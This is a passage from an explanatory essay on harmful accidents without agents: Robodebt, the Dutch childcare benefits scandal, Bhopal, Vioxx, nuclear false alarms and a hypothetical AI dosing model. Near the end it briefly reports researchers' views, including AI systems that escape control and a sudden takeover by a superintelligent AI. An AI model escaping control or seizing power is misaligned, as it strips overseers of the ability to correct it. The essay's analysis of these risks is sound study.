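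The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* describes how two officials kept warnings from having an effect. One intentionally misled colleagues in the Department of Social Services in 2015, as they prepared the Cabinet proposal. The other intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, in 2017. The commission found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct but did not refer either to prosecutors, because it had too little admissible evidence. It cleared the other four people it investigated. One was Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*.

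Robertson (2025), in *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*, writes that the commission announced in June 2024 that it would not carry out this investigation, essentially because doing so would not add value in the public interest. It later reversed that decision and began work in April 2025. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that all the investigations the Royal Commission had asked for are now complete.

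### Deaths and compensation

Some people went without food because of the scheme and some died by suicide, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The Royal Commission examined the deaths of two young men whose mothers gave evidence and was confident that there had been others, but nobody has established how many. Government figures from 2019 showed that 2,030 people had died after receiving a letter between July 2016 and October 2018. The figures did not include causes of death, and some deaths would be expected over two years in any group of several hundred thousand people, so the total does not show how many deaths the scheme caused.

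In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a A$475 million settlement for about 125,000 Robodebt victims, an average of A$3,800 each. This adds to an earlier settlement of A$112 million. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Parliament passed a law in September to protect the payments from tax and income tests, and victims should receive them before the end of 2026, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The firm that financed the class action is appealing over its share (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

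### The Dutch risk score

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement afterwards, so honest parents often have to return some of the money. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authorities, who run the scheme, began using a learned model in 2013 to score each application's risk of being incorrect. Payments stopped as soon as the model selected a family, and the officials who then reviewed high-scoring applications by hand could not see what had raised the score.

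One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Suppose officials can check only the 100 highest-scoring of 10,000 applications, and 1,000 of the applicants are not Dutch. If both groups' scores follow the same bell curve, about 10 of the 100 will be non-Dutch. If not being Dutch adds half a standard deviation to the score, about 28 will be, even if both groups make mistakes at the same rate. This modest addition has a large effect because officials check only the highest scores.

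In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) published *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. It concluded that using nationality in the model was discriminatory, and also unlawful because a less intrusive method was available. The tax service had told the authority in July 2017 that nationality was not a reason for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of the service's benefits office admitted that the statement had been incorrect or incomplete.

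### All or nothing

The checks would have done much less harm if the consequences had been proportionate. Suppose childcare costs €20,000 a year and the benefit covers 90% of it, or €18,000. The parents should pay the other €2,000 but pay only €1,900. Under a proportionate rule, they would be entitled to 90% of the €19,900 actually paid, or €17,910, and would return €90. The tax authorities could instead demand the whole €18,000, 200 times as much. They could also demand it all back over a missing signature.

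Amnesty International describes a second rule that made this worse. If officials had labelled parents as fraudsters and the parents owed more than €3,000, the authorities assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and those parents could not repay in instalments. The authorities also had to show that their fraud detection paid for itself, which gave them a reason to reclaim as much as possible. Families lost their homes, and many parents who asked which document was missing got no answer.

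Appeals did not help for years because the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. It then decided that the law had always allowed the authorities to take proportionality into account. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned a month later. A second inquiry reported in 2024 that parliament, the government and the courts had all failed to protect people, and that something similar could happen again.

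### The cost of putting it right

About 70,000 people have registered as possible victims, and the government has recognised 44,000 parents, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*, from October 2026. The budget for redress is approaching €12 billion. That is about €270,000 for each recognised parent, but the budget has to cover running the operation as well as the payments.

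The number of actual victims may be much smaller. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports on an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. Each received €30,000 or more. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this too, and the wrong payments delayed help for actual victims.

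The government wants to finish compensating victims by the end of 2027. One foundation that assesses extra compensation handles about 300 claims a month but would need to handle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The state may also owe more, because in November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that it had acted unlawfully towards the children of one victim and could have foreseen the harm to them (van Arendonk, 2026, *Rechter oordeelt*). EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that a promised review of all cases in which authorities took victims' children into care is on hold.

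### What the software did

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to check | Software compared tax records with reported income | A learned score chose some families, and fraud investigators chose others |
| Setting the debt | Software averaged a year's income | Officials reclaimed everything after a small error |
| Proof | Officials made recipients find old payslips | Officials asked for evidence without explaining what was missing |
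| Appeals | The department did not apply tribunal rulings to similar debts | The highest administrative court backed the rule until 2019 |

Software caused more of the harm in Australia than in the Netherlands, although the Australian software was much simpler. It set the debt amounts and let the department send letters about fifty times as fast as staff had handled cases before. Without it, averaging income would still have been wrong but would have affected far fewer people. Officials and ministers chose the method, shifted the burden of proof and kept the scheme running.

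In the Netherlands, the model influenced which families came under suspicion, but the recovery rules determined how much they suffered. The all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined some families if the authorities had selected them at random instead of using the model. If the authorities had kept the model but reclaimed only what parents really owed, families would still have faced discriminatory checks and interrupted payments, but few would have been ruined. Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal.

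### Why years were not enough

Having time to correct a mistake doesn't help until someone notices it. In both countries, each case looked like a dispute over one person's paperwork.

Suppose an agency raises 10,000 debts and 6,000 of them are false. Proving a debt false takes weeks of searching for old records, so only 5% of those 6,000 people manage it. The agency cancels 300 debts and concludes that its error rate is 3%, when it is 60%. Making it harder to object would lower the agency's estimate further without reducing the number of false debts it raises.

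The agency could have estimated the true error rate to within about five percentage points by having staff check 400 debts chosen at random. At ten hours per debt, this would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work. If all 6,000 victims spent 20 hours each on their own cases, they would spend 120,000 hours, and none of them would learn how many other victims there were.

Corrections also failed to spread. Loose coupling can slow the spread of a remedy as well as a failure. Each of Carney's rulings cancelled or reopened one person's debt. The department did not appeal, though an appeal would have led to a public ruling, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other victims could not cite them. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme survived numerous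 tribunal decisions against averaging.

The pattern became visible when someone gathered many cases together. In the Netherlands, the lawyer Eva González Pérez represented many parents who had used the same childminding agency, and saw that the tax authorities were treating them all alike. In 2017 the national ombudsman reported on 232 families from this group and found the authorities' approach disproportionately harsh. In Australia, volunteers collected victims' stories on a website, and a legal aid service brought the test case that ended the scheme.

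The Australian department also had slack that the households lacked. It had years in which it could have paused the letters, but its debt collection could reach a household's money at once. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026) describes how the benefits agency took A$11,500 from a Melbourne woman's bank account without warning. Perrow's chart rates the coupling inside an office, but a family living from one payment to the next is tightly coupled to that office, because it has no savings to live on during an appeal.

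Officials had also designed some slack to protect people, but it went unused. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that staff could mark vulnerable people for exclusion or extra help, but did so inconsistently, and the marks often lapsed.

Two scandals can't show how often loosely coupled systems fail, because inquiries don't examine the mistakes that welfare offices correct every day. The scandals are also consistent with Perrow's theory, since he predicted only that loosely coupled systems would rarely have system accidents, and neither scandal was one. The harm from Robodebt's income averaging, for example, was foreseeable, since a tax expert could have worked out in an afternoon what it would do to a student with a summer job.

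### Disasters that build up unnoticed

The British sociologist Barry Turner's explanation seems to fit these cases better. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he studied 84 official British accident reports and found that most disasters had a long history. An organisation starts with accepted beliefs about what is dangerous. During what Turner called the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but people overlook or misinterpret them. Eventually something happens that nobody can explain away, and the organisation has to change its beliefs.

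One of Turner's main cases was Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of waste from a coal mine slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966 and killed 144 people. Residents had complained about the heaps for years, but the coal industry thought of danger as something underground. Turner found that organisations often dismiss complaints from outsiders because they assume outsiders don't understand the business. They also let a well-defined problem, which he called a decoy, distract them from the real one.

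Both features appear in the Dutch case. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes how a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. This fraud strengthened the benefits office's existing focus on catching organised abuse. Officials looking for gangs then treated parents with incomplete paperwork as suspects.

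Perrow treats time as protection against accidents, but Turner thinks faults also accumulate over time. Perrow's remedy is to loosen the coupling or simplify the system. Turner would instead try to get information to people who can act on it. More slack would have done little for Robodebt's victims as long as the department did not look for errors.

Turner's account fits less well after the first year or two. In his account, hazards build up unnoticed and do their damage at the end, but here the first wrong letter already harmed someone, and by 2017 newspapers, tribunal members, lawyers and thousands of victims had described the problem in public. From then on, money probably explains more of the delay, because the Australian government had already counted the expected savings in its budget and the Dutch authorities needed fraud detection to cover its own costs.

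### Accident or policy

Kroll and colleagues claim that organisations usually know of the hazards behind disasters, and that is plainly true here. It is harder to say whether harm that continues after so many warnings still counts as an accident.

People in the Netherlands disagreed about whether the scandal was an accident, and Amnesty International cites both sides. The journalist Jesse Frederik wrote that it had tens of thousands of victims but no perpetrators. On this view, politicians, officials and judges each made defensible decisions that together caused a disaster. Alex Brenninkmeijer, a former national ombudsman, saw a failing system and rejected the word "accident". An official advisory committee had already concluded that the benefits office deliberately sought out the limits of enforcement and crossed them.

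Harm can result from policy even if nobody wanted all of it, though Frederik's view is plausible as an account of motives. Reclaiming whole years of benefits was policy from the start, because officials did it on purpose, under a rule they could have described, and the court approved it. The effect of using nationality as an input is closer to an accident. Someone chose the input deliberately but may have thought of it as a neutral statistic, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that data processing can discriminate unintentionally.

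In 2015 most of the people who approved Robodebt may have believed it was lawful, partly because an official had misled the department responsible for the law. For those who did, the first false debts were an accident, though a negligent one. By 2017 the department had tribunal rulings against its method and could see that some of its debts were false.

From 2017 at the latest, Robodebt looks more like policy than accident. A defender could answer that every benefit system makes some errors, and that officials could know about a few thousand without accepting hundreds of thousands. Some officials may also have trusted the Ombudsman's 2017 report, which criticised how the department treated people but did not find the scheme unlawful. These arguments are a fair defence of a junior official, or of a minister who relied on that report. They don't excuse people who had read the legal warnings,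 and they are a weak defence of the department as a whole, which could have sampled its own debts at any time.

The classification affects which safeguards could have worked. An alarm on the rate of cancelled debts might have caught an honest mistake in the first months. After that, the people who would have received the alarm already knew about the complaints, and only someone outside the department with the power to stop the scheme, such as a court, could have helped.

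## Whether accidents without agents can reach catastrophic scale

None of the software accidents described so far is known to have killed more than a few hundred people, although some went on for years. This could be luck, but there is also an argument that accidents without agents will stay at serious scale. It has three premises:

1. A catastrophe needs many conditions at once, and they rarely coincide.
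2. A system without goals does not adapt to defeat the people correcting it.
3. People stop a harmful system once they notice the harm.

If all three premises are true, most faults do limited harm and the few dangerous ones end soon. A catastrophe is then unlikely but still possible, so the dispute is mostly about how unlikely it is and whether AI changes the odds.

### Why there has been only one Bhopal

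The best evidence for the first premise comes from Perrow. *Accidents, Normal* points out that hundreds of chemical plants with as much catastrophic potential as the one in Bhopal had existed for decades, but a disaster like Bhopal's had happened only once. The American government counted 17 releases with the same potential in the United States over 20 years, and none became a catastrophe.

Perrow argues that a release of toxic or explosive material kills thousands only if many things go wrong together. The amount has to be large, and either a wind has to carry it towards people or a spark has to ignite it. People have to live nearby in houses that let the gas in, with no warning and no idea that it is poisonous, and the plant's emergency response has to fail.

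One missing condition can be enough to prevent a catastrophe. A vapour cloud that could have destroyed a Florida suburb formed at night, when no cars were around to ignite it. The Flixborough chemical works in England exploded on a Saturday in 1974, when few workers were there and most of the townspeople were out shopping. The year after Bhopal, hospitals treated about 100 people after a similar leak at another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia. That leak released less gas, the gas was somewhat less toxic, and few people were outside.

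The 17 releases are weaker evidence than they seem. If each had a one in ten chance of becoming a catastrophe, all 17 would still turn out harmless about one time in six. The record of hundreds of plants over decades is more convincing, but it shows only how often the conditions coincided in the past, when most of those conditions had separate causes.

### What happened at Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The tank held about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid used to make the pesticide. The water and the chemical reacted, the tank heated up, and gas escaped over the city. A refrigeration unit should have kept the liquid cold, but managers had switched it off months earlier. A scrubber should have neutralised the escaping gas, but it could not cope with so much. A flare should have burned off the rest, but it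 was out of service for repairs.

Union Carbide blamed a disgruntled worker for the water that entered a chemical tank at the Bhopal plant in 1984, while other investigators blamed workers who were flushing out pipes. In either case, nobody seems to have meant to poison the city, and the plant had no goals. A machine therefore doesn't need goals to harm thousands of people.

Perrow did not class Bhopal as a system accident because he considered it avoidable, but that classification does not limit how much harm an accident can do. A company that makes large mistakes with a shared AI model could also cause a disaster that better management would have prevented.

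Bhopal also shows how conditions that look independent can share a cause. If three safeguards are each out of action on 5% of days, independently of one another, all three are out on one day in 8,000. But the Bhopal plant was losing money, and its managers had cut spending on staff and maintenance. One decision to save money can weaken every safeguard at the same time, for months.

A shared AI component could cause several steps in a process to fail together. A hospital might use one language model to calculate a dose, check the prescription and answer a nurse's question about it. If the model is wrong about the drug, all three steps can fail for the same patient. Buying the three services from different companies would help only partly, because their models often make the same mistakes.

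### When correction comes too late or not at all

The second premise, that an accident without an agent does not adapt to countermeasures, is true, but it helps only once people have understood the fault. The gas leak at Bhopal did not adapt to countermeasures, and it still killed thousands of people.

People may also keep a system running even though it does nothing to protect itself. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) argues that if AI systems become part of power grids or the internet, many people may be unwilling to accept less reliable service in exchange for being able to switch the systems off easily. FirstEnergy's staff faced a small version of this problem in 2003, when they decided against restarting their control software.

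The third premise assumes that people notice the harm in time and can stop it. The Future Society lists response capacity that "exists on paper only" among the problems with handling AI incidents. Even a prompt response can't undo deaths that happened before anyone noticed the harm, and people sometimes take a very long time to notice.

The painkiller Vioxx is an example of slow detection. Merck sold it from 1999 until 2004, when the company withdrew it after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. Heart attacks are so common that a doctor could not tell which patients would have had one anyway. A trial published in 2000 had found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among those taking an older drug, but Merck suggested that the older drug was protecting the heart. In 2005 David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration and colleagues estimated that Vioxx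 had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Vioxx had no goals and could not resist withdrawal, and Merck eventually stopped selling it. But so many people had taken the drug by then that the harm was far above the threshold for a catastrophe. The same could happen with software that slightly raises the rate of a common cause of death.

### What the software is connected to

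A program can poison or crush people only through a pump, a vehicle, a weapon or a person who acts on its output. This suggests that the size of a software disaster depends on what the software is connected to, not on how serious the programming mistake is.

The spacecraft Mariner 1 was lost in 1962. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that warns of catastrophic accidents without ill intent, attributes the loss to a single missing hyphen. The loss was expensive but killed nobody, because the spacecraft carried no crew. An equally small mistake in a program that controls the gates of a dam could drown the residents of a town. Bianchi and colleagues make a similar point when they ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly only 80% of the time, and answer that it might depend on what happens when it doesn't.

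The claim is right, but only if "connected" includes connections through people. In the spring of 2026, an American intelligence analyst used AI to help prepare a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how the report circulated across the armed forces, which began planning a response. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that American forces prepared to intercept the ship and that the account relies on four anonymous sources.

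Keating (2026) reports in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that military planes were already in the air when someone found the mistake, and that one source believed the incident "almost started a war". A list of everything the analyst's software could control would have included nothing dangerous, because the software was connected to the planes only through people who believed the report.

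The published accounts don't explain how the analyst used the AI, so how much it contributed is unclear. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to pass on their uncertainty. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where the data came from.

To judge how bad an accident could get, a company should ask how people and machines will act on a system's output if nobody checks it independently, and what would happen if the output stopped arriving. For example, patients can die if a program that only schedules oxygen deliveries to hospitals fails, even though it doesn't control any patient's treatment.

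### A hypothetical dosing model

An invented example makes it easier to see which factors matter. Suppose 2,000 hospitals, about a third of the number in the United States, use the same model to set drug doses for 50 patients a day each. An update makes 2% of the doses wrong, and 5% of the wrong doses are fatal. The daily number of deaths is

2,000 × 50 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 100

The same fault in a model without goals can cause a serious accident or a catastrophic one, depending on how long someone takes to find it. It kills 300 people if found in three days and 6,000 if found in 60 days.

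The next table changes one thing at a time and keeps the 60 days, except in the last row.

| Change | Deaths |
|---|---|
| No change | 6,000 |
| Only 20 hospitals receive the update during the 60 days | 60 |
| The model sets doses for only 5 patients a day in each hospital | 600 |
| Pharmacists catch 80% of the wrong doses | 1,200 |
| Pharmacists trust the model and catch only 20% | 4,800 |
| Pumps refuse extreme doses, so only 0.5% of wrong doses are fatal | 600 |
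| Someone finds the fault after 3 days | 300 |

No single safeguard has to be perfect, because the factors multiply. Pharmacists who catch 80% of the wrong doses and pumps that cut the fatal share to 0.5% would together reduce the deaths to 120. But this assumes they catch different mistakes. If the pharmacists mainly catch the extreme doses, which the pumps would have blocked anyway, using both is hardly better than using the pumps alone.

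Using five different models in 400 hospitals each would limit the deaths from any one fault to 1,200. If each of the five were as likely to develop such a fault as the single model was, the average number of deaths over the years would stay the same, but they would be spread across more, smaller accidents, which are easier for a health service to cope with.

Time to detection is the hardest factor to estimate. Each hospital would have one wrong dose a day and one extra death every 20 days. If 2% of these patients die even without the error, each hospital would have about 60 deaths in 60 days anyway, and nobody there would notice three more.

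An agency that counted deaths at all 2,000 hospitals would do much better. It would expect about 2,000 deaths a day, with a standard deviation of about 44. Suppose it raises an alarm when the total excess reaches four standard deviations, which would very rarely happen by chance. Over *T* days the standard deviation of the total grows to 44√*T*, while *d* extra deaths a day add up to *dT*. The alarm therefore goes off after about (177/*d*)² days.

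| Extra deaths a day | Days until the alarm | Deaths by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 310 |
| 50 | 13 | 630 |
| 20 | 78 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 314 | 3,100 |

In this calculation, a milder fault kills more people before it is detected, because detection takes much longer. A fault that kills 100 people a day stays at serious scale, while one that kills 10 a day reaches catastrophic scale in less than a year. Detection would take even longer in practice, because death rates vary with the seasons and few health services count deaths as quickly as the calculation assumes.

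Staff would probably find most dosing faults much sooner, from a single absurd dose. A fault could last 60 days only if the wrong doses looked reasonable, such as a dose that suits most adults but is too high for someone with weak kidneys. The best protection would be to have a pharmacist check individual cases by working out the dose without seeing the model's answer, since this could reveal the fault without waiting for deaths.

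Hundreds of American hospitals were using a model made by the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when Wong and colleagues tested it in 2021. At the hospital system they studied, it missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. They did not show that the model had caused any deaths, and doctors were also looking for sepsis themselves. But a widely used medical model can perform much worse than its buyers expect before anyone outside the company publishes a test of it.

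### False alarms of nuclear attack

A dosing model can harm only the patients it reaches, but a false warning of nuclear attack could lead to millions of deaths. There have been several false warnings, and the software that produced them was simple by today's standards.

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned that none had detected any missiles, and dismissed the warning within about six minutes. The United States later built a separate testing site to keep test data off the live computers.

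On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had detected nothing, so he reported the alert as a false alarm.

A war that started this way would have been an accident without an agent. Leaders would have launched missiles deliberately, but only because they believed a false warning, and we could explain the warning system's mistake by its inputs, rules and connections without attributing any aims to it.

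It is uncertain how close either event came to war. Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. As with the incidents Sagan studied, the outcomes could be evidence of luck or of good defences.

Both alarms ended because someone could compare the warning with a source that did not share the fault. In 1979 the officers could check with the sensor stations, and Petrov could check the radar and draw on his own idea of how a war would begin. The first premise of the bounded-harm argument held both times, since one condition for catastrophe was missing. That condition was missing because two sources of information were separate, and a later redesign could unintentionally remove that separation.

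### AI in nuclear command

American early-warning systems are already partly automated, but people still interpret the alerts, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a machine-learning program for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. In 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

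These tools could prevent some false alarms. Agahi suggests that AI could recognise a faulty sensor from unusual patterns in its readings, or compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles. But a program that recognises a launch may still lack the political context needed to judge whether it is an attack, and Petrov relied partly on that kind of judgement.

Better accuracy could also make people trust the remaining false alarms more. Suppose a false alarm reaches a country's leaders once in ten years, and each one has a 1% chance of leading to a launch. The risk is then 0.1% a year, or about 5% over 50 years. If AI prevents three quarters of the false alarms, but leaders' greater trust makes each remaining one four times as likely to lead to a launch, the risk stays the same. Nobody knows the real figures, but fewer false alarms alone wouldn't show that a warning system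 has become safer.

Combining the sources is also dangerous because operators who see only one merged assessment can't compare radar with satellites, as the officers did in 1979. They could keep that protection if at least one source reached them without passing through the shared model.

Governments have promised to keep people in charge of launching nuclear weapons. Keating reports that in 2024 the United States and China issued a joint statement that AI systems should not have the authority to launch them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* had called on nuclear-armed countries to make such a commitment clear. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision.

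A promise to leave the launch decision to people would not have prevented the false alarms of 1979 and 1983. People already made that decision, and the danger was that they would believe a false warning. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human authority into operational safeguards. These could include minimum times for checking a warning and a ban on running exercises on live equipment.

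The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* reports that countries are already integrating AI into nuclear systems without the safety frameworks they need to manage the consequences. The organisation wants every country with nuclear weapons to carry out a new review of how its systems could fail.

### How bad researchers think it could get

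In a 2023 essay, Bianchi and colleagues mention an automated system in India that denied someone food rations, after which the person starved. Given this case, they were too optimistic even then in expecting no fatal risks from AI soon. They reasoned that the systems of the time were specialised for tasks without violent outcomes, but companies and armed forces have since connected AI to far more dangerous work.

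Kroll and colleagues object to asking about risk "from AI" in general, but they do not argue that AI accidents must stay small. They compare AI with Bhopal and Chernobyl, and they want to prevent "large-scale crises" as well as everyday failures. They think nobody can say how bad an AI accident could be without describing a particular hospital or weapons programme, including its managers and their incentives. The dosing example supports this view, since the same faulty model killed from 60 to 6,000 people depending on how the hospitals used it.

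The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a country that fails to regulate the use of AI will suffer most of the resulting accidents itself, so countries have little reason to race each other into unsafe uses. They draw a comparison with nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one in nuclear weapons, partly because people near the plants objected. Companies can sometimes leave others to suffer the harm from poor safety, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to reward safety in many cases and want regulation to deal with the rest. In a set of slides with the same title, Narayanan writes of our preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we’re on track".

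The comparison with nuclear power is only partly reassuring, because fallout from Chernobyl crossed many borders. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow for an exception, writing that if one company's AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehaviour could cause catastrophically widespread data loss. That example involves an agent, but a faulty update to an ordinary program with the same reach could do similar damage. They propose avoiding such concentration and making society more resilient, so that it can absorb a failure wherever it starts.

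They admit that governments have done too little of this. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* describes hospitals, schools and power grids as under-defended. It is mainly about deliberate attacks, but a hospital that can't work without its computers is also vulnerable to an accidental outage. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, so their optimism doesn't cover nuclear warning systems.

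Hendrycks and colleagues treat accidents that arise from complex systems and poor safety cultures as one of four main sources of catastrophic AI risk, alongside malicious use, competitive races and AI systems that escape control. They think a failure to stop AI races, rather than an accident, is the most likely cause of human extinction or permanent collapse. But races also make accidents more likely, because competitors in a hurry have less time for testing.

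In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes how a catastrophe could happen without a single enormous accident. The paper contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, with "accumulative" ones. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions weaken economies, governments and public trust until society collapses irreversibly after an event it would otherwise have survived.

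An example shows how damage could accumulate. Suppose a country keeps a 30-day reserve of medicines and can rebuild it by one day's worth a month. One outage a year that uses up ten days' worth does no lasting damage. With two such outages a year, the reserve shrinks by eight days' worth annually and is gone in about four years. The next outage leaves patients without medicine, although it is no worse than the earlier ones.

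People who see the reserve shrinking can buy more. Accidents often lead to improvements, as they have in aviation, so a series of small failures can leave a society stronger. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but thinks they may not keep up with the damage. The outcome depends on whether anyone measures what is being lost, and public trust is much harder to measure than a stock of medicine.

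Kasirzadeh's main scenario, set in 2040, also involves more than accidents. Criminals break into household devices, people use AI to engineer pathogens, and networks of hijacked machines have some agency of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this reliance on attackers. They worry more about companies and governments using AI in their own interests, and think the resulting harms will be extremely serious but are unlikely to threaten human survival.

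### Evidence for thousands of deaths and for millions

Strong evidence shows that accidents without agents can kill thousands of people, but it comes from other technologies. Besides Bhopal and Vioxx, examples include the 1975 failure of the Banqiao dam and others in China, which killed about 26,000 people by the official count. For software, the nearest thing to evidence is the FAA's forecast for an unfixed 737 MAX fleet, which implied roughly 2,600 deaths. One design would have caused those deaths, but in separate crashes over decades, and regulators grounded the aircraft first.

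The mechanisms that would let AI cause an accident of this size already exist separately. Many organisations use the same models, the models make plausible mistakes, and people trust the models too much. Nobody has documented a case in which these combined to kill thousands. The dosing example shows that they could, but its numbers are invented, so it can't be used to estimate how likely this is.

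Scaling up the dosing accident would not be enough to kill millions of people. At 100 deaths a day, the faulty model would take over 27 years to kill one million. A non-military accident on that scale would probably have to interrupt food, power or medical supplies in many countries for weeks or months, with every fallback failing too. No known software accident has come close. Kasirzadeh describes how societies might become fragile enough for this, but does not try to locate the critical thresholds.

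Nuclear weapons are the exception, because they can kill millions within hours and a false warning could lead someone to use them. In 2022 Xia and colleagues estimated that more than five billion people could die of famine after a war between the United States and Russia. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 show that ordinary faults can start a sequence that might lead to such a war. People stopped the sequence early both times, so these cases don't show how likely the remaining steps are.
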